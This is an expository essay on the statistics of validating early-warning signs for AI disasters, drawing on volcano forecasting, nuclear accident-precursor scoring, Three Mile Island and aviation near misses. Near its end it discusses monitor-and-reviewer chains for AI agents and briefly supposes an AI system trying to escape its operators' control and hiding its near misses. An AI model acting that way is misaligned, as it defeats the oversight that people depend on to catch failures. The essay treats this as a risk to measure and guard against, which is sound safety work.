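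Even in a short record, a few failed forecasts can be enough to reject a claim that a method is almost always right. A method that was right 90% of the time would miss at least three forecasts in a set of four only about once in 270 sets. Showing that a method has modest skill takes many more events.

This arithmetic assumes that each forecast is a separate test. The 12 sealed forecasts at Axial all concern one eruption, and if their dates are spread over several years, one could be right by luck. A fair test compares the whole series with a naive alternative. Oregon State University has an unusually good one, because 84 visitors to a marine science open day in April 2025 guessed when the volcano would erupt.

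Kilauea, in Hawaii, shows how much repetition helps in testing forecasts. Its current eruption comes in episodes that are often only days or weeks apart, and scientists forecast them from the tilt of the ground. On February 28, 2025, they expected the next episode between March 4 and 6, and it began on March 4. There had been 55 episodes by October 17, 2026, enough to test a method properly. But *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists* (Big Island Video News, 2026) reports that the scientists stopped forecasting before the 55th, because the ground was moving irregularly, and resumed afterwards. Pausing was sensible, but anyone scoring the forecasts has to record the pauses, because a forecaster could look skilful by forecasting only the easy cases.

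### Sealing a forecast of AI incidents

A sealed forecast of AI incidents would have to settle in advance most of what these experiments left open.

| What to fix in advance | Example for AI | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with AI as a necessary cause | counting a plateau as a crash |
| Source | a named database, as it stands six months after the window closes | late entries and reclassified incidents |
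| Exposure | incidents per million agent tasks, from named companies' logs | mistaking wider use for greater danger |
| Window | 12 months, starting after the hash appears | windows that are already open |
| Schedule | one forecast a month, including "no warning" | silence in difficult periods |
| Replacement | every forecast keeps its score after a newer one appears | moving the goalposts |
| Method | a hash of the computer code as well as the forecast | unnoticed changes to the model |
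| Judges | a named panel, independent of the forecasters | generous marking |
| Opening date | a fixed day, whether or not a disaster happens | files that stay closed indefinitely |

The file should also give a probability and a scoring rule. One common rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower average scores are better, and the forecaster would have to beat a rival who repeats the base rate every month.

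The judges would have the hardest job. For disputed cases such as the Minab strike, they would need a third verdict, "undecided", and the scoring rules would have to cover it.

Secrecy is also harder to defend for forecasts of AI disasters than for forecasts of an underwater volcano's eruptions. Someone who sealed a forecast of a deadly AI failure, and believed it, would have good reason to disclose it. They could show it privately to the developer and the regulator, but if that prevented the disaster, the forecast would be recorded as a false alarm. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent incidents raise fewer of these problems and could be scored within a year or two, though someone who predicts those incidents well might still be bad at predicting a disaster.

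## How many events and how much data a precursor claim needs

Showing that accelerating incident rates warn of AI-caused disasters requires data on enough disasters to establish that an acceleration usually comes first, and on enough small incidents to tell an acceleration from chance. Databases add hundreds of incidents a year, but there are hardly any disasters, so a claim based on many incidents can still be almost untested.

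### How many disasters would validate a sign

Suppose that k disasters have happened and the same sign came before every one. The sign's detection rate, the share of all such disasters that it precedes, could still be well below 100%, because a mediocre sign can have a lucky run. If the true rate is d, the chance of k successes in a row is d^k. The lowest rate that we can't reject at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

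d = 0.05^(1/k)

| Disasters, all preceded by the sign | Lowest detection rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A strict reader who counts no AI-caused disasters has no data for this calculation. A lenient reader who counts the Minab strike and the two Boeing crashes has three cases, so a sign that preceded all three might still miss almost two-thirds of future disasters. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent cases and the same anti-stalling system was at issue in both crashes. The formula also assumes that someone chose the sign before looking at the cases. A single miss raises the number of disasters needed to support a 90% detection rate from 29 to 46.

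Taking more measurements of each case doesn't make up for having few cases. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used temperature readings taken every 20 minutes inside ten beehives in northern Italy. Five colonies were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one, so random guessing would score 50%. Variance scored 53% and autocorrelation 38%. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, at 66%.

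With five colonies of each kind, there are only 25 pairs to compare, so 66% means the indicator got 16 or 17 of them right. More readings from the same hives would not add any pairs. At the threshold that looked best, the average temperature eventually set off an alarm in all ten colonies, including the five that survived.

### What a clean record can show

Surgeons face a similar problem when none of their patients has ever had a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend taking 3/n as the approximate 95% upper limit on the complication's probability after n operations without it, provided n is more than 30. If the probability is p, the chance of no complications in n operations is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

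For events spread over time, the upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 divided by the number of years without an event, and this version also works for short records. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If there have been no AI-caused disasters in the four years since, the upper limit is 0.75 a year, or three disasters every four years. Lowering the limit to one disaster per hundred years would take 300 years without one.

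The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant over those 300 years. AI use and abilities have grown greatly since 2022, so a lack of events in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a sign with a known detection rate will be wrong most of the time if disasters are rare enough, as the alarm from the predator experiment would be. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula, where d is the detection rate, b the base rate and f the false-alarm rate:

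share of alarms that are right = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

Suppose that a sign precedes 90% of disasters and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. At a base rate of 1% a year, about 8% of its alarms would be right, but that share depends heavily on the base rate:

| Yearly chance of a disaster | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 111 |
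| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.4 |

The sign is equally good in every row, since an alarm always multiplies the odds of a disaster by nine (90% divided by 10%). The odds after an alarm still depend on the starting odds, and ignoring those is the prosecutor's fallacy again. For AI, the starting odds are the part we know least about. The upper limit of 0.75 disasters a year corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one in any given year, and at that base rate 91% of alarms would be right. The true rate could also be far lower, so we can't tell from four years without a disaster whether alarms would nearly always be right or nearly always be wrong.

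A lower false-alarm rate would help but would be hard to prove. For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take roughly 330 quiet years without a false alarm. Watching many companies at once might provide those years of data sooner, if their false alarms were independent.

Precursor claims are much easier to test on a volcano that erupts often. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, averaged the daily number of earthquakes over five days and issued a five-day alarm when the average was high. This crude method caught 65% of eruptions with alarms that covered less than 20% of the time, so an eruption was more than three times as likely as usual during an alarm. Most people would call that a real precursor, although it gave many false alarms. The same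 increase would raise a 1% chance of an AI-caused disaster to a little over 3%.

Assuming the worst about an unknown false-alarm rate can understate the chance that an alarm is real. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test catches nearly every case. No false positives had been seen, and a false-alarm rate of zero would make it certain that Casey was ill. With the rule-of-three upper limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance drops below 2%. The researchers' own estimate, which included what medical experts knew about the test, was 5.3%.

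The upper limit produces the least alarming answer of the three, even though it looks like the careful choice. An official who assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a new AI warning system would make the same mistake and take its warnings too lightly.

### How many incidents it takes to see an acceleration

Even when an acceleration is real, it is hard to predict the date of the disaster from it. Bell and colleagues (2013), in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*, tested the best possible case. They simulated earthquakes that followed the inverse Omori law exactly, so the only source of error was the random timing of individual earthquakes. In a typical example, the build-up lasted 500 days and the forecaster predicted the date 25 days before the eruption. One forecast in ten was more than eight days early or late when the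 forecaster already knew the law's exponent, which sets how sharply the rate rises. That error grew to more than 18 days when the forecaster had to estimate the exponent.

An 18-day error is large when only 25 days remain, since it could put the eruption one week or six weeks away. Bell and colleagues also found that false alarms are inherent in the mathematics of the law, presumably because a chance run of closely spaced earthquakes can look like the start of the final rise. In real sequences, the earthquakes departed systematically from the law and the errors were larger, especially near the eruption.

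The straight-line method, in which an engineer plots one divided by the rate and extends the line to zero, does worse still. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, simulated 200 records of a material that failed on day 1,000. In every record, the method predicted failure too early throughout the last third of the period. Inverting event counts creates a similar bias. If the true rate is four events a month and an analyst records two in one month and six in the next, the inverses are 0.5 and 0.17. They average 0.33, but the inverse of the true rate is 0.25. This overestimate is largest early on, when counts are low, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon.

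Fitting the curve directly to the counts removed most of this bias in the simulations. With the real earthquakes before Etna's 1989 eruption, both methods predicted the eruption too early, but the inverse method often gave a date that had already passed. An analyst looking for a singularity in AI incidents should not start by plotting the inverse of the monthly count, even if the points fall close to a straight line.

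Boettiger and Hastings did a similar exercise for critical slowing down. Their three data sets were a simulated population on its way to collapse, water fleas that experimenters pushed towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to a glaciation. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial series from each model and tried to tell the two groups apart, either by looking for a rising trend in the variance or by comparing how well the two models fitted each series.

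| Data set | Readings | Crashes caught at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance | Crashes caught at a 5% false-alarm rate: model comparison | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

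A method that catches 5% of crashes and gives false alarms 5% of the time is no better than chance. The variance method did that badly on the water flea data and only slightly better on the ice core data, which had the most readings. Model comparison did much better, but it still missed 39% of crashes in the simulated population. If the base rate of crashes there were 1%, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

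The method raised no false alarms in 500 stable series, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 0.6%. If the rate were that high, with a 90% detection rate and a base rate of 1%, about 60% of alarms would be correct. All these figures are optimistic, because the artificial series came from the same models that the method was choosing between.

Shorter records can produce false warning signals. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Li (2026) simulated series of 18 readings with sudden jumps and looked for rising variance in the four readings before each jump. Variance rose about 73% of the time, whether the jump was half a standard deviation or five. Li concludes that the test was probably detecting noise.

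Li also measured how much data it takes just to detect a jump. With 30 readings, a standard method identified a single jump of two standard deviations about 80% of the time. For a database that averages 19 independent incidents a month, that would be a jump to about 28. The jump came halfway through the series, so an analyst using monthly counts would have 15 months of data from after the change, which is far too late for a warning.

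Measuring more often does little to shorten the wait for a warning. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a bee colony whose foragers died at a slowly increasing rate. The variance and autocorrelation gave statistically significant warnings only after about 1,600 days. One-year records contained no lasting signal, even with ten readings a day. A developer who logs an AI system every second but replaces it after eight months could have the same difficulty.

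The lack of a warning signal is also weak evidence of safety. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* that a system with many parts can approach a tipping point while the observed part stays steady until very near the end. For instance, a company might track its AI system's error rate when the real change is in how carefully staff check the output.

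### How clustering imitates acceleration

Most of these calculations treat incidents as independent. In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, each event temporarily makes others more likely:

λ(t) = λ₀ + the sum of Φ(t − tᵢ) over all past events

Here λ is the rate at time t, λ₀ is the background rate, and Φ is the extra rate due to an event at time tᵢ. This extra rate fades over time. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks, and *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) applies one to attacks of pain in people with sickle cell disease.

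AI incidents could trigger one another in the same way, for example when fraudsters copy a successful trick. Reports can also cluster when the incidents don't, if one dramatic failure sends journalists looking for others. Databases can add to this clustering. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in four-day windows, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that an incident that stays in the news longer can become several entries.

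Suppose a database has 100 entries one month and 140 the next. If the entries are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 100, so most analysts would call it a real increase. But if every incident produces four entries, there were really only 25 and 35 incidents, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The effect is similar when incidents trigger other incidents. If each incident triggers half a further incident on average, then over long periods 100 incidents give about as much information about the rate as 25 independent ones.

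*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes among its methods a negative binomial model, which partly accounts for clustering by allowing counts to vary more than they would if events were independent. An analyst who uses it will mistake fewer bursts for trends but will need more data to recognise a real trend. Bell and colleagues' method picked the right growth curve from 20 simulated earthquakes only 70% of the time, and they warn that clustering would make the choice even more uncertain.

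Clustering can also create an acceleration in hindsight. If events come in bursts, the days just before any chosen event are more likely than average to fall within a burst. This is how the inverse Omori law arises in the model by Helmstetter and colleagues, although the long-run rate there is flat. *Properties of Foreshocks and Aftershocks of the Non-Conservative SOC Olami-Feder-Christensen Model* studies a different earthquake model and shows 15 individual sequences, each with more than 1,000 foreshocks. The foreshock rate increased almost not at all in any single sequence, and the acceleration appeared only in the average of many. So a thousand small AI incidents before one disaster might not reveal an acceleration that exists on average.

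Poor records can have the same effect as clustering. In *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (2013), the volcanologist Andrew Bell explains that as instruments became more sensitive, they picked up more small earthquakes. Earlier studies did not allow for this and counted some data twice, so they found a rise in activity before eruptions "even when there wasn't one".

Evenly spaced events make forecasts more precise. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2018), in *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes*, studied 960 earthquakes in the 24 hours before an explosion at Tungurahua, in Ecuador. The earthquakes came at nearly regular intervals that shortened as the explosion approached, and a forecast made in hindsight was only an hour late. But in the last 200 minutes they came so fast that their signals merged. The catalogue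 then missed some of them, and the estimated time of the explosion drifted later. People who log AI incidents might similarly fall behind during a crisis, when the count matters most.

### What the remedies assume

Researchers can make up for the shortage of disasters by using information from elsewhere, but they have to assume that it applies to AI.

Disasters in other technologies are one source of evidence. Dams, aircraft and chemical plants could easily supply the 29 disasters needed to support a claim of a 90% detection rate. This works only if the warning sign precedes AI disasters about as often as it precedes the others. If a sign works well in some industries and badly in others, the number of industries matters more than the number of disasters. Twenty-nine disasters from three industries might then support a lower bound on the detection rate closer to 37% than to 90%. Nuclear power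 and aviation also have long near-miss records, which the next section examines.

Another option is to start from an informative prior, an estimate that the analyst makes before seeing the data. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the upper limit for the new agent to 0.11%. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, which is reasonable for two products with the same purpose. For AI, it is much harder to choose an older technology to base the prior on.

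Using a "noninformative" prior, which is supposed to add nothing to the data, still requires a choice, because statisticians have several and Winkler and colleagues show that they give different estimates when no event has occurred. After ten years without a disaster, three of the usual ones put the chance of a disaster in the next year at 8.3%, 4.5% and effectively zero.

Experts with real opinions would disagree even more. One might believe the yearly chance of a disaster is 10%, as firmly as if that figure came from ten years of data, while another believes it is 0.1%, as firmly as if from 1,000 years of data. After ten years without a disaster, their estimates would be 5% and just under 0.1%, still about 50 times apart. Stating their beliefs as priors at least makes the disagreement visible, so others can argue about it.

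Smaller events are the most tempting substitute because there are so many of them. Suppose that 100 AI incidents have each killed at least one person and that their sizes follow a power law. With an exponent of −0.7, we would expect about six of them to have killed 50 or more people, compared with 0.3 for an exponent of −1.5. This calculation assumes that the power law continues unchanged up to the largest events, which Sornette denies. Someone who believes that AI disasters will be dragon-kings can't consistently use small incidents to estimate how often those disasters will happen.

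Small incidents could still help test whether a sign precedes medium-sized ones. But in the model by Helmstetter and colleagues, the average acceleration is the same before earthquakes of every size, so finding that the sign precedes medium-sized events would not show that it can distinguish the largest.

Developers can also generate rare failures on purpose. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ordinary testing would take three billion runs without a failure to rule out a higher rate. The paper instead uses importance sampling, in which researchers test an altered system that fails more often and then correct for the change. If the altered system fails once in 100 runs, and each failing run is ten million times less likely in the original, the original fails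 about once in a billion runs.

*SCARCE* (2026) builds on a related technique, subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Researchers can then estimate each step's probability from a few hundred runs. An expert usually chooses the steps, but SCARCE learns them from data.

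Both methods could greatly improve estimates of how often a particular system fails in a particular way. They assume that the artificial route to failure covers the routes the real system would take. Converting a failure rate into a disaster rate also requires assuming how often a failure does enough harm to cross the threshold.

Causal models describe how a disaster would come about, so knowledge of the mechanism can make up for missing cases. This is why model comparison did so well for Boettiger and Hastings. Their model assumes that the system is heading for a saddle-node bifurcation, where the stable state disappears, and that conditions worsen at a steady pace. If either assumption is wrong, the error rates in the table don't apply. The first assumption doesn't hold in the three bee colony models that Proverbio and colleagues examined. In those models the healthy state shrinks gradually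 to nothing, which may be why the average temperature was a better guide than the variance.

A causal model might treat an AI accident as a chain of failures. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one task in 1,000, an automated monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, and a human reviewer approves one in 100 of the errors the monitor missed. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in ten million tasks. But the errors the monitor misses may also be harder for the reviewer to catch. If the reviewer approves half of them, the accident rate is one in 200,000 tasks, or 50 times higher.

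Analysts sometimes try to be safe by using an upper limit for every step. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism. If each of three limits is three times the best estimate, their product is 27 times the product of the best estimates. It is better to measure the link between the steps. A developer could plant known errors in an agent's work, find the ones that the monitor misses, and count how many of those the reviewers approve. A few hundred planted errors would distinguish a 1% approval rate from a 50% one without waiting for a disaster.

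## Near-miss records in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analyzed chains of failures like these for decades, using faults at real power plants. Its main concern is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break up or melt. The last such accident at a US commercial plant was at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, so the agency can learn very little from counting accidents. Its analysts instead estimate how close each serious fault came to damaging the core, without waiting for smaller faults to become more frequent.

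### How the NRC scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after Three Mile Island, partly on the advice of a review committee that had reported the year before the accident. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant owners must by law report certain events. Each year a national laboratory in Idaho reviews 100 to 200 of their reports and screens out about 85%. NRC analysts examine the rest and run those that still look serious through a computer model of the plant.

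The model contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each step. The analyst adjusts it to match the event by marking the equipment that failed as failed and leaving other equipment some chance of failing. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what went wrong. For a hidden fault that didn't shut the reactor down, such as a broken backup generator, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

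NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds:

| Probability of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| at least 1 in 1,000,000 | precursor |
| at least 1 in 10,000 | important precursor |
| at least 1 in 1,000 | significant precursor |

The agency sets a higher minimum threshold for some events that disrupt a running reactor, to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put it out. The conditional probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A faulty part in a backup generator at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, did count, because it put the generator out of action for 96 days. Hunter (2025) reports both cases in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence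 Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. A database built from news stories would probably include the fire and miss the generator.

These events fit the definition of a precursor used so far, because core damage was more likely than usual while the fault lasted. But the lead time may be only hours, and the danger from the fault ends once workers repair it. The score is mainly useful for finding weak defences.

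### A storm in Iowa

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and most of the cooling equipment needs electricity. Two diesel generators supplied the electricity until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Storm debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, but operators bypassed the strainer.

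Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250. One sequence accounted for about 35% of that:

| Defence | What happened | What the sequence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | all six sources damaged | the same |
| Two diesel generators | both ran | both fail |
| Two high-pressure cooling systems | one kept the reactor supplied with water | both fail |
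| Restoring power | took about 25 hours | not done within 30 minutes |

Without portable pumps and generators, the probability would have been about ten times higher, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. But the industry had little experience of using them in emergencies. An earlier review suggested that the portable generators were 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start as the permanent ones, and Hunter's main estimate multiplied the failure rates by three. So even in an industry with decades of records, the score depended partly on a judgement about new equipment, and most AI safeguards are at least as new.

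NRC inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance at Duane Arnold, so a system that recorded only mistakes and misconduct would have missed the event there, one of the most serious of the decade.

### What the trend leaves out

The NRC identified ten precursors in 2024, two of them provisional, from 165 event reports. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the rate over the decade, and took this as evidence that plant owners were managing risk effectively.

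That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on little data. At an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one year in five. Hunter also tested eight narrower groups of precursors and found one significant trend, a decline at boiling-water reactors. If the nine tests were independent and the underlying rates had not changed, there would be a 37% chance of finding at least one significant trend.

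The count also treats all precursors equally, although two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Duane Arnold's score and date show that it was one of the two. Plant owners could prevent half of the other 72 and still reduce the total by less than a fifth. The NRC therefore also tracks the summed risk, which showed no trend either.

Sorting the events by cause may be more useful than looking for a trend. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record. This could still be chance, but inspectors can use it to decide which machine to check, which they could not do with a rise in total incidents.

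Future precursor counts may be hard to compare with these. The NRC classified eight of the ten precursors in 2024 based on inspection findings. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC later approved its largest changes to reactor oversight since 2000, including changes to inspections and how it screens their findings. A drop in precursors could therefore reflect safer plants or only different inspections.

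### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open and letting cooling water escape. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that the remaining water reached boiling point within six minutes, while the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, rose to its maximum. The high level was dangerously misleading, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up into the tank. About 25 minutes passed before an operator realised that the relief valve was open and shut a backup valve.

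Eighteen months later, nearly the same thing happened at Three Mile Island.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| First problem | loss of water to a steam generator | loss of water to both steam generators |
| Relief valve | stuck open | stuck open |
| Time until operators stopped the leak | about 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
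| Result | no core damage | about half the core melted |

At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed that the power holding the valve open was off, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. They also cut back the emergency water supply because the pressurizer appeared nearly full. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later defended them in an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

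Probably no one could have found this warning in a rate. The NRC's list of significant precursors, which analysts compiled after the accident, has one event in 1976, eight in 1977 and seven in 1978. The count jumped and then levelled off, so someone looking for acceleration in early 1979 would have been reassured. The programme's scores would not have singled out Davis-Besse either. Its score, a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, tied for the lowest of the 15 events in 1977 and 1978. The highest was 30%, at Rancho Seco in California.

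The Davis-Besse event was informative because Babcock & Wilcox had designed both that reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, so the same valve failure could give operators the same false impression at either plant. NRC records show another warning at Three Mile Island itself, where a relief valve stuck open in March 1978 after a fuse blew.

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, understood the significance of this precursor more than a year before the accident. In February 1978 he wrote that a similar event at full power could well damage the core, and he recommended new instructions for operators. The presidential commission on the accident found that the company had not sent the instructions to its customers by the time the accident happened.

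### Whether the scores are right

Comparing the sum of the conditional probabilities with the number of core-damage accidents gives a rough check on them. The probabilities for significant precursors from 1973 until Three Mile Island add up to about 0.9, so we would expect roughly one core-damage accident, and there was one. The probabilities for those from after the accident until 2002 add up to about 0.1, and there were no core-damage accidents in that period.

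The match is encouraging but proves little. Two events, Rancho Seco and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, contribute 0.7 of the total, and the analysts scored the early events in hindsight. With only one accident to compare against, the scores could be five times too low or 40 times too high by the usual small-sample bounds.

The difference between the two periods is better evidence, since it depends less on the exact scores. The most recent significant precursor on the list dates from 2002, when workers discovered that leaking coolant had eaten into the lid of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, published in June 2026, lists no event at a commercial nuclear plant for the 2025 fiscal year. The accident record alone could hardly show this improvement, because it contains one accident in the first period and none in the second.

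### Heinrich's ratio

The NRC's method assumes that some near misses reveal much more than others, whereas an older idea treats them as interchangeable. Herbert Heinrich proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. If that ratio held for AI, 3,000 harmless failures would imply about ten serious ones, and a rise in harmless failures would warn of a rise in serious ones.

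Heinrich did not publish the underlying files, so later critics could not check the figures. The original claim was also narrower than the popular version. It concerned similar accidents to the same person, such as repeated slips on one staircase, where luck partly determines whether a fall breaks a bone. The claim does not imply that reducing slips would also reduce explosions.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Most workplace injuries come from things like falls and cuts, and preventing those would not have stopped the explosion, which came from a tower that workers had overfilled with flammable liquid.

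Minor and severe events can also move in opposite directions. *Lytx report shows crash severity easing, but minor collisions on the rise* reports that in commercial vehicle fleets in 2025, low-severity incidents rose by 16% but severe crashes per mile fell by 4%. A forecast of severe crashes based on the minor incidents would have got the direction wrong. However, the data cover only one year, and the vehicle cameras Lytx sells may have become better at recording small bumps, so this isn't a proper test of Heinrich's ratio.

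A fixed ratio of near misses to accidents is most plausible within a single accident sequence. If relief valves stick open 100 times and operators miss one in 50, we should expect about two serious leaks. The ratio changes if the operators get better training or a worse control panel.

### Incidents and crashes in aviation

Aviation has a much larger record of small failures than nuclear power. The US National Transportation Safety Board must by law investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Airlines and pilots also report many incidents that harm nobody.

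Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, tested whether incidents and nonfatal accidents show which airlines are dangerous. Among large US airlines in the 1990s, those with more of these events had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible explanation is that careful airlines report more of them.

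Fatal crashes are also too rare for the comparison to work. Suppose an airline operates 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal crash per ten million flights. It would average one crash every 20 years, so over six years a safe airline could easily look worse than a dangerous one. The result is a good reason not to rank airlines, or AI developers, by how many incidents they report, but it doesn't show that incidents are useless as warnings.

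Single incidents can be far more revealing. On October 28, 2018, the anti-stall system on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor the system used. The fault recurred the next morning under a different crew, and the aircraft crashed, the first of two MAX airliners to do so.

The US Federal Aviation Administration then made a calculation much like the NRC's, estimating that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to an analysis that a congressional committee released in December 2019. Over 45 years, that would be one every three years on average. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The estimate was right that the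 danger was high, but it could not predict how soon the next crash would come.

### What AI would need

Scoring AI near misses this way would require a model of how accidents unfold, a list of the barriers that could stop them, and reports of incidents in which some of those barriers failed.

The agent from the earlier example illustrates such a score. Suppose it makes a dangerous error, the automated monitor misses it, and a human reviewer stops it. Most incident databases would leave this out because nobody was harmed, but two of the three defences have failed. The conditional probability of an accident was then the reviewer's approval rate, which was 1% or 50% in the earlier example. If one such accident in 1,000 is large enough to count as a disaster, the near miss had a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming one, and the NRC would investigate an event with either probability.

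Reports of this kind are scarce. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, and most legal duties to report begin only once harm has occurred. Automated logs would not be enough, since people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents in a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template, which would help produce more reports but would not show how close each event came to disaster.

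Other researchers have started to build the missing model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows methods from nuclear power and other high-risk industries to trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm to society. Its probabilities depend heavily on assessors' judgement, because AI has no records comparable to the nuclear industry's on how often a pump or generator fails. The NRC had to guess in this way about portable generators, but an AI analyst would have to guess about almost every step between an ability and the harm.

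Better records could gradually replace those guesses for accidents in a hospital or a company, where the barriers are known and stay in place for a while. For misuse, the barriers might include a model's refusals, the developer's monitoring of accounts and the difficulty of obtaining materials. But unlike a generator failure, an attacker who gets past one barrier may deliberately look for a weakness in the next, so a failure rate measured on ordinary users could be far too low. The same problem would arise with an AI system that was trying to escape its operators' control, and it might be best at hiding its near misses.

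## Counts of AI incidents and what makes them rise

Nobody scores AI near misses the way the NRC scores reactor faults, so most people who look for warning signs in AI use public lists of incidents. These lists keep growing, but to interpret that growth we need to know how an event gets onto a list and how long that takes.

### Who decides what counts

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, modelled on the CVE Program, a register that gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that people curate the entries and that every incident needs at least one published report. The public can submit reports, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the incident. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Stanford HAI considers this manual process more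 reliable than automated collection, but slower, and skewed towards prominent events and English-language media.

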